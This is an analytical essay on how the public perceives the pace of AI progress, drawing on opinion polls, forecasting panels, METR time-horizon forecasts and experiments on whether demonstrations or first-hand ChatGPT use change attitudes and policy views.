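Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That counts against the idea that most people think AI has stalled. But the answer depends on what people expected and how well they remember it, so someone who expected nothing from AI could be surprised by modest progress.

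A daily survey might be better at catching a reaction to a particular model, but the daily series on support for AI development covers only about 330 people a month. If about half of them support further development, chance alone can easily produce a seven-point gap between the month before a major release and the month after. A real shift between those months would have to be about 11 points for the survey to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Chance can produce a gap of 15 points between single weeks.

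GPT-5's launch would therefore have had to change opinion dramatically to stand out in that series. Gradual trends over many months are easier to see, but support for AI development is again a value judgement rather than a belief about how fast AI is advancing.

### What the public expects by 2040

Forecasts avoid some of these problems because they ask what people think will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, while others did very well on a public forecasting site (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

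In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Institute asked the panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), and agriculture at level 9 (the millennium). Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

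Each person divided 100% probability among the levels, and the Institute used these probabilities to calculate the person's expected level. For example, someone who gives levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 7.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
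|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public's rise of 0.07 is equivalent to moving seven percentage points of probability up one level. Superforecasters moved the equivalent of 39 points. The Institute doesn't report the number of repeat respondents from the public, so the public's small rise may not reflect a real change.

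Individual forecasts were also fairly stable in the other groups, though the averages don't show it. According to the Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more. The most common view among superforecasters did change, from "technology of the decade" in 2025 (38%) to "technology of the century" by spring 2026 (43%).

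Superforecasters changed their views the most, even though they qualified in tournaments about geopolitics. Many of them presumably have no technical training in AI, so they count as non-experts here. Unlike Marta, they habitually look up evidence and revise their forecasts. This is the survey's most encouraging result for people like Garrison Lovely, who think the public would take AI more seriously if it could see the progress. But superforecasters could have changed their minds because of AI company revenues, conversations with the experts or their own use of AI, and the survey didn't separate these from benchmark scores.

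Expected impact also differs from perceived pace. Someone could watch AI improve quickly and still think regulation or public hostility will limit its effect by 2040. A person who already expected rapid improvement in 2025 had no reason to raise their forecast when it happened.

In opinion polls, most Americans say AI is moving too fast, yet members of the public on the panel expect less from it than experts and superforecasters do. They are also less optimistic about it. Only 42% expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

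### From three hours to eight

The spring survey also included two questions about an actual benchmark, METR's time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel forecast how long it would be by the end of the year and the date by which AI would be able to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success.

The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. But the public's median date for reaching eight hours was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

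Going from 1.5 hours to three means one doubling in 255 days. Getting from three hours to eight takes another 1.4 doublings, because

log₂(8/3) ≈ 1.4

At the same rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in 361 days, at the end of December 2027. If it instead grew in a straight line, adding 1.5 hours every 255 days, the remaining five hours would take 850 days, until late April 2029. The same calculations can extend the other groups' forecasts.

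| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours if growth stays exponential | Eight hours in a straight line | Median date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |

The public expected the horizon to reach eight hours in the middle of 2037, about eight years later than even a straight line implies. For that to happen, the horizon would have to grow by about half an hour a year after 2026, less than a quarter of the speed the public expected for the rest of 2026. Experts also gave a date later than their straight line implies, so laypeople aren't the only ones who can make this mistake.

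The two medians may not reflect a mistake, because they needn't describe the same person's forecasts. Suppose Ana expects two hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2040. Ben expects three hours by the end of 2026 and eight in 2028. Carol expects five hours by the end of 2026, then a long stall that delays eight hours until 2037. The group's medians are three hours and 2037, though nobody gave both answers. Ben's forecasts fit steady growth, and Carol's late date follows from the stall she expects.

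### Why the public's date is so late

Exponential growth bias could explain why people chose 2029 over 2027, since it would lead them to add hours when they should multiply them. It does not easily explain the next eight years. If the horizon kept doubling every 255 days, someone who expected only eight hours by the middle of 2037 would need a θ of about 0.9 in Stango and Zinman's formula, where a θ of 1 means expecting no growth at all. A person with such a strong bias would be unlikely to have predicted a doubling in the first eight months.

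But this calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them, and half of the public forecast three hours or less. Someone who expected 1.9 hours by the end of 2026 and assumed linear growth after that would reach eight hours in August 2037. Growth bias could explain many of the late dates if they came mostly from people with low forecasts for 2026, but checking this would require the individual answers.

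Another possibility is that people doubt the trend will last, as some well-informed people do. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that AI companies have sped up progress by spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and can't keep raising its share of their computing budgets. It still says AGI could be about three years away, so people can expect a slowdown without expecting AGI to take until 2037.

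Experts also expressed doubt in answering another of the panel's questions. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to very rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant without transforming much. One commenter argued that the post significantly misreported the answers to this question, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

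A small increase in doubt can move a median date by years. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 60% chance that the horizon keeps doubling and reaches eight hours by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance that it stalls for ten years. Her median date is 2027. If she lowers the first chance to 45%, her median moves to the late 2030s. The gap between 2028 and 2037 could therefore come from a fairly small difference in how likely people think a stall is.

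Some respondents may not have thought much about the question. A sensible year-end forecast was easy to make, since anyone who saw the current figure of 1.5 hours could double it. Estimating a date for eight-hour tasks takes more work, and "in about ten years" is a natural answer about any technology that sounds difficult. There is a little evidence that the public's knowledge of AI hasn't kept up with the technology. In Quinnipiac University's polling, 45% of Americans said in March 2026 that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025. But people who learn more about a subject sometimes rate their knowledge lower, so these figures are weak evidence of how much attention people paid.

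People may also have pictured messier tasks than METR's. Someone who reads about eight hours of software work may imagine a full day in an office, with unclear requests, interruptions and an annoyed customer. Doing that job reliably is much harder than reaching an eight-hour time horizon, so it would be reasonable to predict a later date for it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same people to forecast the horizon at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the date when it will reach 80 hours. People with growth bias would add roughly the same number of hours each year, while those who expect a stall would add fewer each year. Inattentive people might put eight-hour and 80-hour tasks in the same year, and would probably change their answers if asked again a week later. Describing a sample task to half of the respondents would show how much the forecasts depend on the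 tasks people imagine.

The figures also went out of date quickly. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. This reached the public's median forecast for the end of the year more than seven months early.

Someone who checked METR's chart twice that spring would have seen a sudden leap, but it came partly from METR's publishing schedule. AI didn't double in ability between 20 April and 8 May. METR publishes estimates once it is confident in them, and it warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. At the time, it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

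By June, METR was having trouble measuring the newest models. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities with this test, but judged that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

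### Agreement about what AI can do now

The panel compares the public with people who study AI or forecast as a hobby, whereas *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares American adults with staff at Anthropic, which builds AI. Anthropic asked both groups mostly the same questions in August 2026. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

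The two groups surveyed, 10,980 adults in an online panel and 1,334 members of staff, largely agreed about what AI could already do. A Korean summary of the survey, Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes the method in more detail. The researchers listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. They told respondents to consider only what was technically possible, not whether any company would use it.

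This result counts against Lovely's worry that ordinary users can't see AI's progress. If the public already sees present AI much as Anthropic's staff do, there is little misunderstanding to correct by telling people the latest score. The two groups disagree more about where AI is going. A chart of how quickly scores have risen addresses that disagreement more directly, though people must still decide whether the rise will continue.

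The survey probably makes the public look somewhat better informed than it is. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them from that question's results. With them included, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have been between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. People can also agree that AI writes good emails without knowing how well it does on an eight-hour programming job.

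Anthropic's staff are not a neutral standard either. People who expect AI to advance rapidly are more likely to join an AI company, and a company that is raising money benefits when others share that expectation. The 91% figure measures what people close to the technology believe, and they are sometimes wrong.

The gap was just as wide on questions about work. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. On average, staff thought AI would be able to handle 75% of their working time, while American workers put the figure at 28%.

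The staff's present experience of AI may explain some of this. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Sacher and colleagues attribute the difference to how each group experiences AI rather than to different theories of the economy, since in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. That is plausible, but programmers at an AI company also do work that AI is especially good at.

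In late September, the pollster repeated the questions with 7,613 adults. According to Park's summary, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about five weeks. That is a larger change than chance would normally produce in samples of this size.

Public expectations can rise quickly, at least on one question. But the answer to that question changed the most out of a long list, so it probably overstates the general movement. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median American's answers implied 2030 growth of 5.4% in the August survey and 5.6% in the September one. The staff's answers implied 17.1%. Nobody controlled what people saw between the two polls, so the change could have come from a benchmark result, a news story or a different mix of people joining the panel.

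### The forecasters' own record

People who follow benchmarks closely have often overestimated or underestimated them. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at year's end would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a bit less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the forecast in case progress had sped up.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, far outside her original range. If someone who works at METR can be this wrong within two months, the public's forecast of three hours doesn't look especially unreasonable.

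Others expected faster progress than occurred. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that. Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been faster than before but without very large jumps. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

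*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, was further off. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. The commenter was right to doubt the curve, since the best model on METR's chart still had a horizon of only 1.5 hours in April 2026. But the curve's failure did not mean that progress was slow. The 80% horizon grew about sevenfold in the nine months between GPT-5's result and Claude Mythos Preview's, though the multiple is approximate because METR changed some of its tasks during that time.

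This record makes it hard to say how far behind the public is. If the 80% horizon has kept doubling every four months since Claude Mythos Preview's result in May, it would have reached eight hours in late October 2026. The dates forecast by all three groups on the panel would then have been too late, the superforecasters' by more than a year and the public's by more than ten years. Progress looks slower on real work. Naam reports that the horizon OpenAI measured on its own research tasks grew much less between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. By that measure, the people who gave late dates may have understood something about ordinary jobs that the chart doesn't measure.

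## Whether demonstrations and first-hand use persuade more than numbers

Sacher and colleagues thought that Anthropic's staff expect more of AI than the public does partly because their experience of it at work is so different. If so, a campaigner might persuade people better by letting them use an AI than by showing them a chart. Marta, for example, could use one to redo her planting schedule without knowing what a time horizon is.

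Researchers have studied how people react when they watch an AI work, use one themselves or read a vivid story about one. They mostly measured fear of job loss, general attitudes to AI and policy views. They reported no results on how fast people think AI is advancing, so their work is better evidence about how urgent AI seems to people than about its perceived pace.

### Watching an AI do one's own job

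Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig ran the experiment closest to a capability demonstration, described in their unpublished 2025 manuscript *What If You See It?* They showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution.

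Battiston and colleagues describe the video experiment only briefly, and their own experiment tested political statements rather than demonstrations. They don't report the video experiment's sample size, what the comparison group watched, which beliefs it measured, how large the effects were, or whether support for restrictions rose or fell. A rise seems likely, because they cite the experiment as research on how threats to people's own jobs affect their policy views. But the videos could have changed the mind of one worker in fifty or one in five, a difference that would matter to a campaigner.

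The split between policies is plausible, because a nurse or an accountant who has just watched software do the main part of the job might well want someone to slow the software down, while unemployment benefits would help only after the job had gone. The worker may also overestimate the software through human projection, assuming that an AI that can do the hard part of the job can do the rest.

If the comparison group watched nothing, the videos might have worked because they contained new information, whether or not they showed an AI at work. A fairer comparison would be a film that gives similar facts without a demonstration. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) made films of roughly that kind for *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. They randomly assigned 2,000 American and British managers to watch a summary of evidence on AI's productivity benefits, a summary of evidence on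 its potential to displace workers, or a placebo video.

A number about someone's own occupation can also change policy views. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, which changed the levels of taxation and government handouts the workers preferred. The videos apparently did not affect views on redistribution. However, the two experiments used different samples and questions, and workers given a probability of job loss learn of the threat directly, while viewers have to infer it from a video. A benchmark score is less connected to a person's own life than either the probability or the video.

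### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had people use an AI themselves. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three tasks: improving a badly written, hostile email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts about universal basic income was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The median participant took 28 minutes.

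Afterwards, all participants answered the same questions about their jobs and AI.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or other automation is likely to replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 (not significant) |
| I am likely to lose my job because others have better technical skills | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 (not significant) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
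| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |

Using ChatGPT made people like AI more and want fewer limits on it, and the share who saw it as a threat to humanity fell by ten points. These results, especially the last, should discourage anyone who hoped that first-hand use would make AI's dangers feel urgent. Editing an email with a chatbot provides almost no evidence about a threat to humanity, so people may have let a pleasant experience influence their answer to a largely unrelated question.

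The vast majority of people who used ChatGPT rated it as useful, so disappointment probably doesn't explain the lack of job fears. They apparently didn't conclude that an employer might need fewer people once everybody had such a tool. The estimate for job replacement is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about two, so the session could have reassured some people but is unlikely to have frightened many.

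Although the ChatGPT group was less supportive of limits, it was more supportive of government help. On a five-point scale, the group scored 0.21 points higher on whether the government should ensure training for everyone who wants it. It also scored 0.14 points higher on guaranteed jobs and 0.13 points higher on a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed, though the evidence for those two effects is weaker. Members of the group placed themselves a third of a point further left on a scale from 0 (extremely left-wing) to 10 (extremely right-wing).

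Haslberger and colleagues argue that people expected AI to be good for them but worried about others who might lose out. That explanation fits the answers, but the researchers developed it after registering predictions that ChatGPT users would fear for their jobs and become more negative about AI. The shift to the left may also be smaller than it seems. Participants rated their politics just after answering the policy questions, and those who had endorsed several left-wing policies may have felt they ought to describe themselves as more left-wing. The abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), reports only stronger support for "activating" policies, which help people adapt to a changing labour market.

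The averages hide opposite reactions in some groups. Among participants without a university degree, the share who thought they might lose their job to someone with better technical skills rose from about 6% to 14%, while among graduates it fell from about 11% to 8%. Men's support for helping the unemployed rose by about 0.3 points, while women's fell by roughly the same amount. These groups are small, and only about 210 participants lacked a degree, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone bases a campaign on the differences. Still, the session seems to have made some people worry that they might fall behind others who use AI better, a different fear from being replaced by a machine.

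The sample was also unusual. Everyone had a ChatGPT account, compared with only 16% of the people YouGov had asked that spring. Two-thirds were men and almost four-fifths had degrees. Although 23% said they never used ChatGPT and only 30% used it weekly, a complete newcomer might have been more impressed. Participants also answered the questions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the good mood lasted.

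ChatGPT in mid-2023 could polish an email, while today's leading systems can often finish a software job that takes a skilled person a day or more. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' warning that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more. The experiment is good evidence that a helpful tool makes people view AI more favorably, but weaker evidence about how they would react to an AI that finished the whole job without them.

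### Do people who use AI fear it more?

Two American surveys seem to contradict each other on whether first-hand use persuades people. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Those who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who didn't use it at work. Among users, each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even after the researchers controlled for broad occupation, age, education, gender and race.

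The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, surveyed just over 1,500 workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. Those who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs. The group suggests that using AI might work like exposure therapy, because users see its limitations, or that users notice how it helps them.

The surveys must differ for some reason other than users worrying about their own jobs and non-users worrying about everyone else's. People do distinguish between the two. In EIG's survey, 42% called AI a threat to jobs in general and 24% called it a threat to their own career. But non-users were still 18 points more likely than users to see a threat to their own career. That gap is narrower than the one for jobs in general, but it runs in the same direction.

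| | Hartley and colleagues | EIG |
|---|---|---|
| What people estimated or chose | The chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years | Whether AI was a threat, an opportunity or roughly neutral |
| Who counted as a user | Anyone who used generative AI for their job | Anyone who used AI tools for work or personal tasks |
| Users' answers | 25% average chance | About 18% saw a threat to their career |
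| Non-users' answers | 18% average chance | About 36% saw a threat to their career |

The two EIG career figures are estimates based on the 18-point gap, the overall 24% and the one-third of workers who didn't use AI.

The wording of the questions could explain much of the conflict between the surveys. Suppose an accountant uses AI every day and thinks there is a 25% chance she will lose her job to it, but a much better chance that it will make her job more interesting. She would answer 25% in Hartley and colleagues' survey and call AI an opportunity in EIG's. A colleague who has never used AI might put his chance of losing his job at 10% but see no possible benefit, so he would call AI a threat. She would appear more worried than him in the first survey and less worried in the second, even though both answered consistently.

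The results also depend on how a survey defines a user. In EIG's survey, 64% of workers used AI at all but only 36% used it for work, so 28% used it only in their personal lives. EIG counted that group as users, while Hartley and colleagues would have counted them as non-users. Someone who plans holidays with a chatbot but has never seen one at work could easily feel positive about AI and secure in their job. Such people would make users look less worried in EIG's survey and non-users look less worried in Hartley and colleagues' survey.

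People also choose whether to use AI, and those who see it as a threat to jobs may avoid it. If half of those workers used AI, compared with 78% of other workers, EIG would have found a gap of about 30 points even if using AI had changed nobody's mind. Workers who were dissatisfied with their careers, thought good jobs were hard to find or thought America no longer valued hard work were also 18 to 26 points more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs. EIG estimated that these pessimistic beliefs accounted for about 47% of the variation in worry about jobs that its model could explain, and AI use for about 37%.

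The UK experiment avoids this problem because it randomly assigned who used ChatGPT. It suggests use causes some of the optimism, since a single session moved general attitudes by seven to ten points. That is much less than 31 points, although the questions differed. The session's effect on fear of replacement was too small to detect.

Selection could equally explain the pattern Hartley and colleagues found. They think workers learn from using AI that it could do their jobs. But a company that tells its staff to spend ten more hours a week with AI may also be looking for savings, and its staff may be afraid of it. Hartley and colleagues have the same worry elsewhere in their paper, where they avoid using actual adoption to estimate AI's effect on jobs because struggling firms might push workers to adopt it.

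Workers' fears don't seem to have come from seeing large numbers of colleagues lose their jobs. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations that were more and less exposed to AI, using job postings up to February 2025 and employment data up to late 2025. Where an occupation's predicted AI use was ten points higher, job postings fell 2.7% in relative terms. That fall wasn't distinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out one of more than about 8%. They found no clear effect on layoffs either. People may have been forecasting losses that hadn't happened yet, or misreading their own experience, and the researchers say they can't tell which from their data.

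### Helping with the job or doing it

The tasks people use AI for may matter more than how much they use it. Hartley and colleagues compared workers who used AI and had above-median fear of losing their jobs to it with those whose fear was below the median. The more fearful workers were less likely to use it for writing (33.9% against 48.5%) but more likely to use it for technology design (18.9% against 12.9%) and programming (16.9% against 12.8%).

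The researchers argue this is because AI feels like an assistant when it drafts a memo and like a competitor when it does the technical work someone was hired for. This would also explain why the British participants wanted fewer limits on AI after using ChatGPT, while the workers who saw Anelli and colleagues' videos probably wanted more. The British participants used ChatGPT to edit, weigh arguments and understand a text, which are close to the tasks that less fearful American workers give to AI. The workers in the other experiment watched a model do the central task of their occupation.

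This is a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it has gaps. Hartley and colleagues inferred which tasks were central to people's jobs from the kind of task, but a task like writing can be peripheral in one job and central in another, such as journalism. Equipment maintenance and speaking were also more common among fearful workers, which is hard to explain by their having watched an AI take over their core work. The videos also differed from the ChatGPT session in more than the task, because viewers had no part in what the AI produced. Researchers could test the hypothesis by randomly assigning people to use an AI for either a side task or the main task of their job.

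How well people's work goes with AI may also matter. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* used two waves of a national survey of about 1,300 household heads. The share of workers who worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025. In 2025 the researchers also asked workers with some exposure to AI whether they felt more productive since it was introduced.

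| "I feel more productive at work" since AI arrived | Share of these workers | Estimated chance of worrying about job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% |

Fear was highest among workers who felt only some benefit from AI. They had given it some tasks without getting much in return, and 19% of them also said they faced new and unmanageable expectations at work. Workers who felt no benefit generally hadn't given AI any tasks, perhaps because it couldn't do them. Those who benefited most also gave it the most tasks, but seemed to feel that this made them more valuable.

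A demonstration might therefore increase fear if it moves a worker from thinking AI is irrelevant to having to use it and struggling, or reduce fear if it helps a struggling worker become skilled. However, the Boston Fed compared different workers at one time and didn't follow the same workers through these changes. The group with the largest gains also had fewer than 80 people.

The same survey shows why a demonstration might persuade people that AI is advancing quickly without making them fear for their own jobs. About 10% of workers had that fear, while 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%. A warehouse supervisor who watches a video of an AI planning deliveries may conclude that the industry will need fewer supervisors but still expect to keep their own job.

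*What is Work For?* (2026), a paper on labour and politics, groups American workers by what they want from a job. Workers motivated by status were very concerned that AI would threaten their own jobs but less concerned about its effects on society. Those who worked mainly for money were the most anxious about those wider effects. Workers also saw the most risk in the occupations where early evidence suggests automation might occur, so their fears aren't just general unease about technology.

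### One victim or a million

One argument for demonstrations is that they are concrete. An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia tested the effect of concreteness without showing anyone an AI. Each participant read one short story about a harm from AI, such as a biased facial recognition system, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one that followed an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe how widespread the harm was. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

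Concern rose after every story, but it rose significantly more when the story had an individual victim. Readers also found those stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the stories but could not randomly assign how vivid people found them. People who were more alarmed for some other reason may also have rated their story as more vivid.

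This is the best evidence here that something concrete can influence people more than numbers. But the numbers were counts of victims, and nobody compared a story with a test score. Benchmark gains usually don't involve victims. The result might carry over if CivAI shows a legislator a fraudulent email aimed at the legislator's own family, because the family members are the potential victims. It is less likely to carry over to a video of an AI repairing software, which may be impressive and concrete but has no victim.

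The most effective story, about a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only hypothetical one; the others drew on real news reports. Evidently, an imagined event can worry people more than real ones, so a vivid account may raise concern without improving their understanding of what AI can do. Campaigners who want people to have an accurate view of the pace of progress therefore can't judge success by how alarmed people are.

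### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have directly compared a demonstration with a benchmark score. The experiments with videos and with ChatGPT tested first-hand evidence of AI at work, but neither is known to have included a group that saw a score. Studies of stated accuracy told people how accurate a system was, and some then let them watch it perform, but these studies usually measured whether people followed the system's advice.

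One field experiment compared personal experience of an AI with written information about it. In February 2023, researchers hired American workers online and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had decided which task they would get. Some heard that they had been found suitable for the better-paid task and others that they hadn't. The workers then classified comments by experts, which were hopeful about AI, critical of AI, or about fashion, depending on their group. Several days later, 1,502 workers answered an apparently unrelated survey from another employer about using algorithms in decisions such as parole and police patrols.

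Working for an algorithm had no detectable effect on their policy views, whether it had treated them well or badly, even though those workers were less satisfied and put in less effort. Reading the experts' comments shifted views slightly toward what the experts had said.

That result is a reason for caution about how well demonstrations persuade, but an algorithm that assigns tasks doesn't demonstrate much ability. The workers experienced its power over them rather than seeing it do something they had thought impossible. The comments were also verbal arguments, not scores.

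The design of another experiment, with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany, comes a little closer to this comparison. One video presents experts' predictions about AI's economic effects, and another simulates an encounter with AI as a coworker or competitor. Each has a positive and a negative version. But expert predictions aren't benchmark results, and the experiment again measures support for social policy.

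A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether demonstrations persuade people more than numbers do. Researchers could give one group the success rates of last year's and this year's AI on tasks such as fixing a fault in a garden centre's booking system. A second group would watch both systems attempt one of these tasks, a third would get both the numbers and the demonstration, and a fourth would get neither. Everyone would then say how fast they think AI is advancing, and answer again a month later. If about half of people would normally answer "very fast", each group would need roughly 1,570 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups.

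The clips would have to reflect how often each system succeeds. If last year's system succeeded 40% of the time and this year's succeeds 70% of the time, showing one failure followed by one success exaggerates the gain. The researchers could show ten attempts by each system, with four successes for the older one and seven for the newer one, but that demonstration would effectively be a small benchmark.

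### Demonstrations for officials

CivAI and Palisade Research, the two nonprofits that demonstrate AI's abilities to officials, assume that seeing those abilities is more persuasive than reading about them. Neither appears to have published data on what officials believed before and after a demonstration, so the evidence that demonstrations persuade comes largely from what organisers and their guests say about them.

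An official's gratitude after a demonstration is weak evidence that it changed their mind. Officials who accept an invitation are probably more interested in AI than those who decline. They also have reasons to be polite to their hosts, and organisers have reasons to repeat the most favourable reactions. Even an official who was truly astonished may already have believed that AI was advancing fast, and learned only what a particular scam looks like.

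An organisation could measure a change without turning anyone away. If it had 100 legislative offices on its list, it could brief 50 of them, chosen at random, in the spring, survey all 100 in the summer, and brief the rest in the autumn. With so few offices, though, the briefing would have to shift the share answering yes to a question by about 28 percentage points for the researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. With 500 offices, perhaps drawn from several state legislatures, a shift of about 12 points would be enough.

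The survey would need to ask about policy views as well as concern. An official who enjoyed using a chatbot for half an hour might find the demonstration memorable but react as the British participants did, becoming more supportive of retraining and less supportive of limits on AI.

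## Whether believing that AI is advancing fast makes people treat it as urgent

Campaigners hope that people convinced by a chart or demonstration that AI is advancing very fast will worry more, want rules sooner or do something themselves. To test this, researchers have to change how soon people expect AI to affect them, then find out what they want done about it. If people don't believe the message researchers use to change their expectations, the experiment can't show whether believing it would have made AI seem more urgent.

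### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang's experiment on when AI would threaten jobs came closest to testing this. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work and gave their views on several policies.

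Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. As a group, people who read one of the three forecasts were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of these policies.

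The rise in concern may have nothing to do with the forecast dates. People in the three forecast groups had just read that AI might take a wide range of jobs, which could worry someone whether it happens in 2026 or 2060. Only a comparison among the forecast groups can show whether an earlier date feels more urgent, and Menon and Zhang generally found no difference among them.

UC Merced's press article is less consistent. It says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The abstract is more reliable, and it doesn't support the claim that shorter timelines cause more anxiety. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than an imminent date. The 2060 result could also be due to chance. If none of the forecasts had any effect, comparing three of them with a control group would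 still produce at least one significant result up to 14% of the time.

The forecasts probably didn't change people's expectations about when job losses would happen. According to the press article, people who read about AI's rapid development predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their views on the timing of job losses didn't change meaningfully. Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn".

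A small change in belief would make any effect on policy views very hard to detect. Suppose reading the 2026 forecast made people's expected date two years earlier on average, and each year raised support for limits on automation by one percentage point. Support would then rise by two points. If the four groups were about equal in size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about eight points between two of them, so it would probably have missed a two-point gap.

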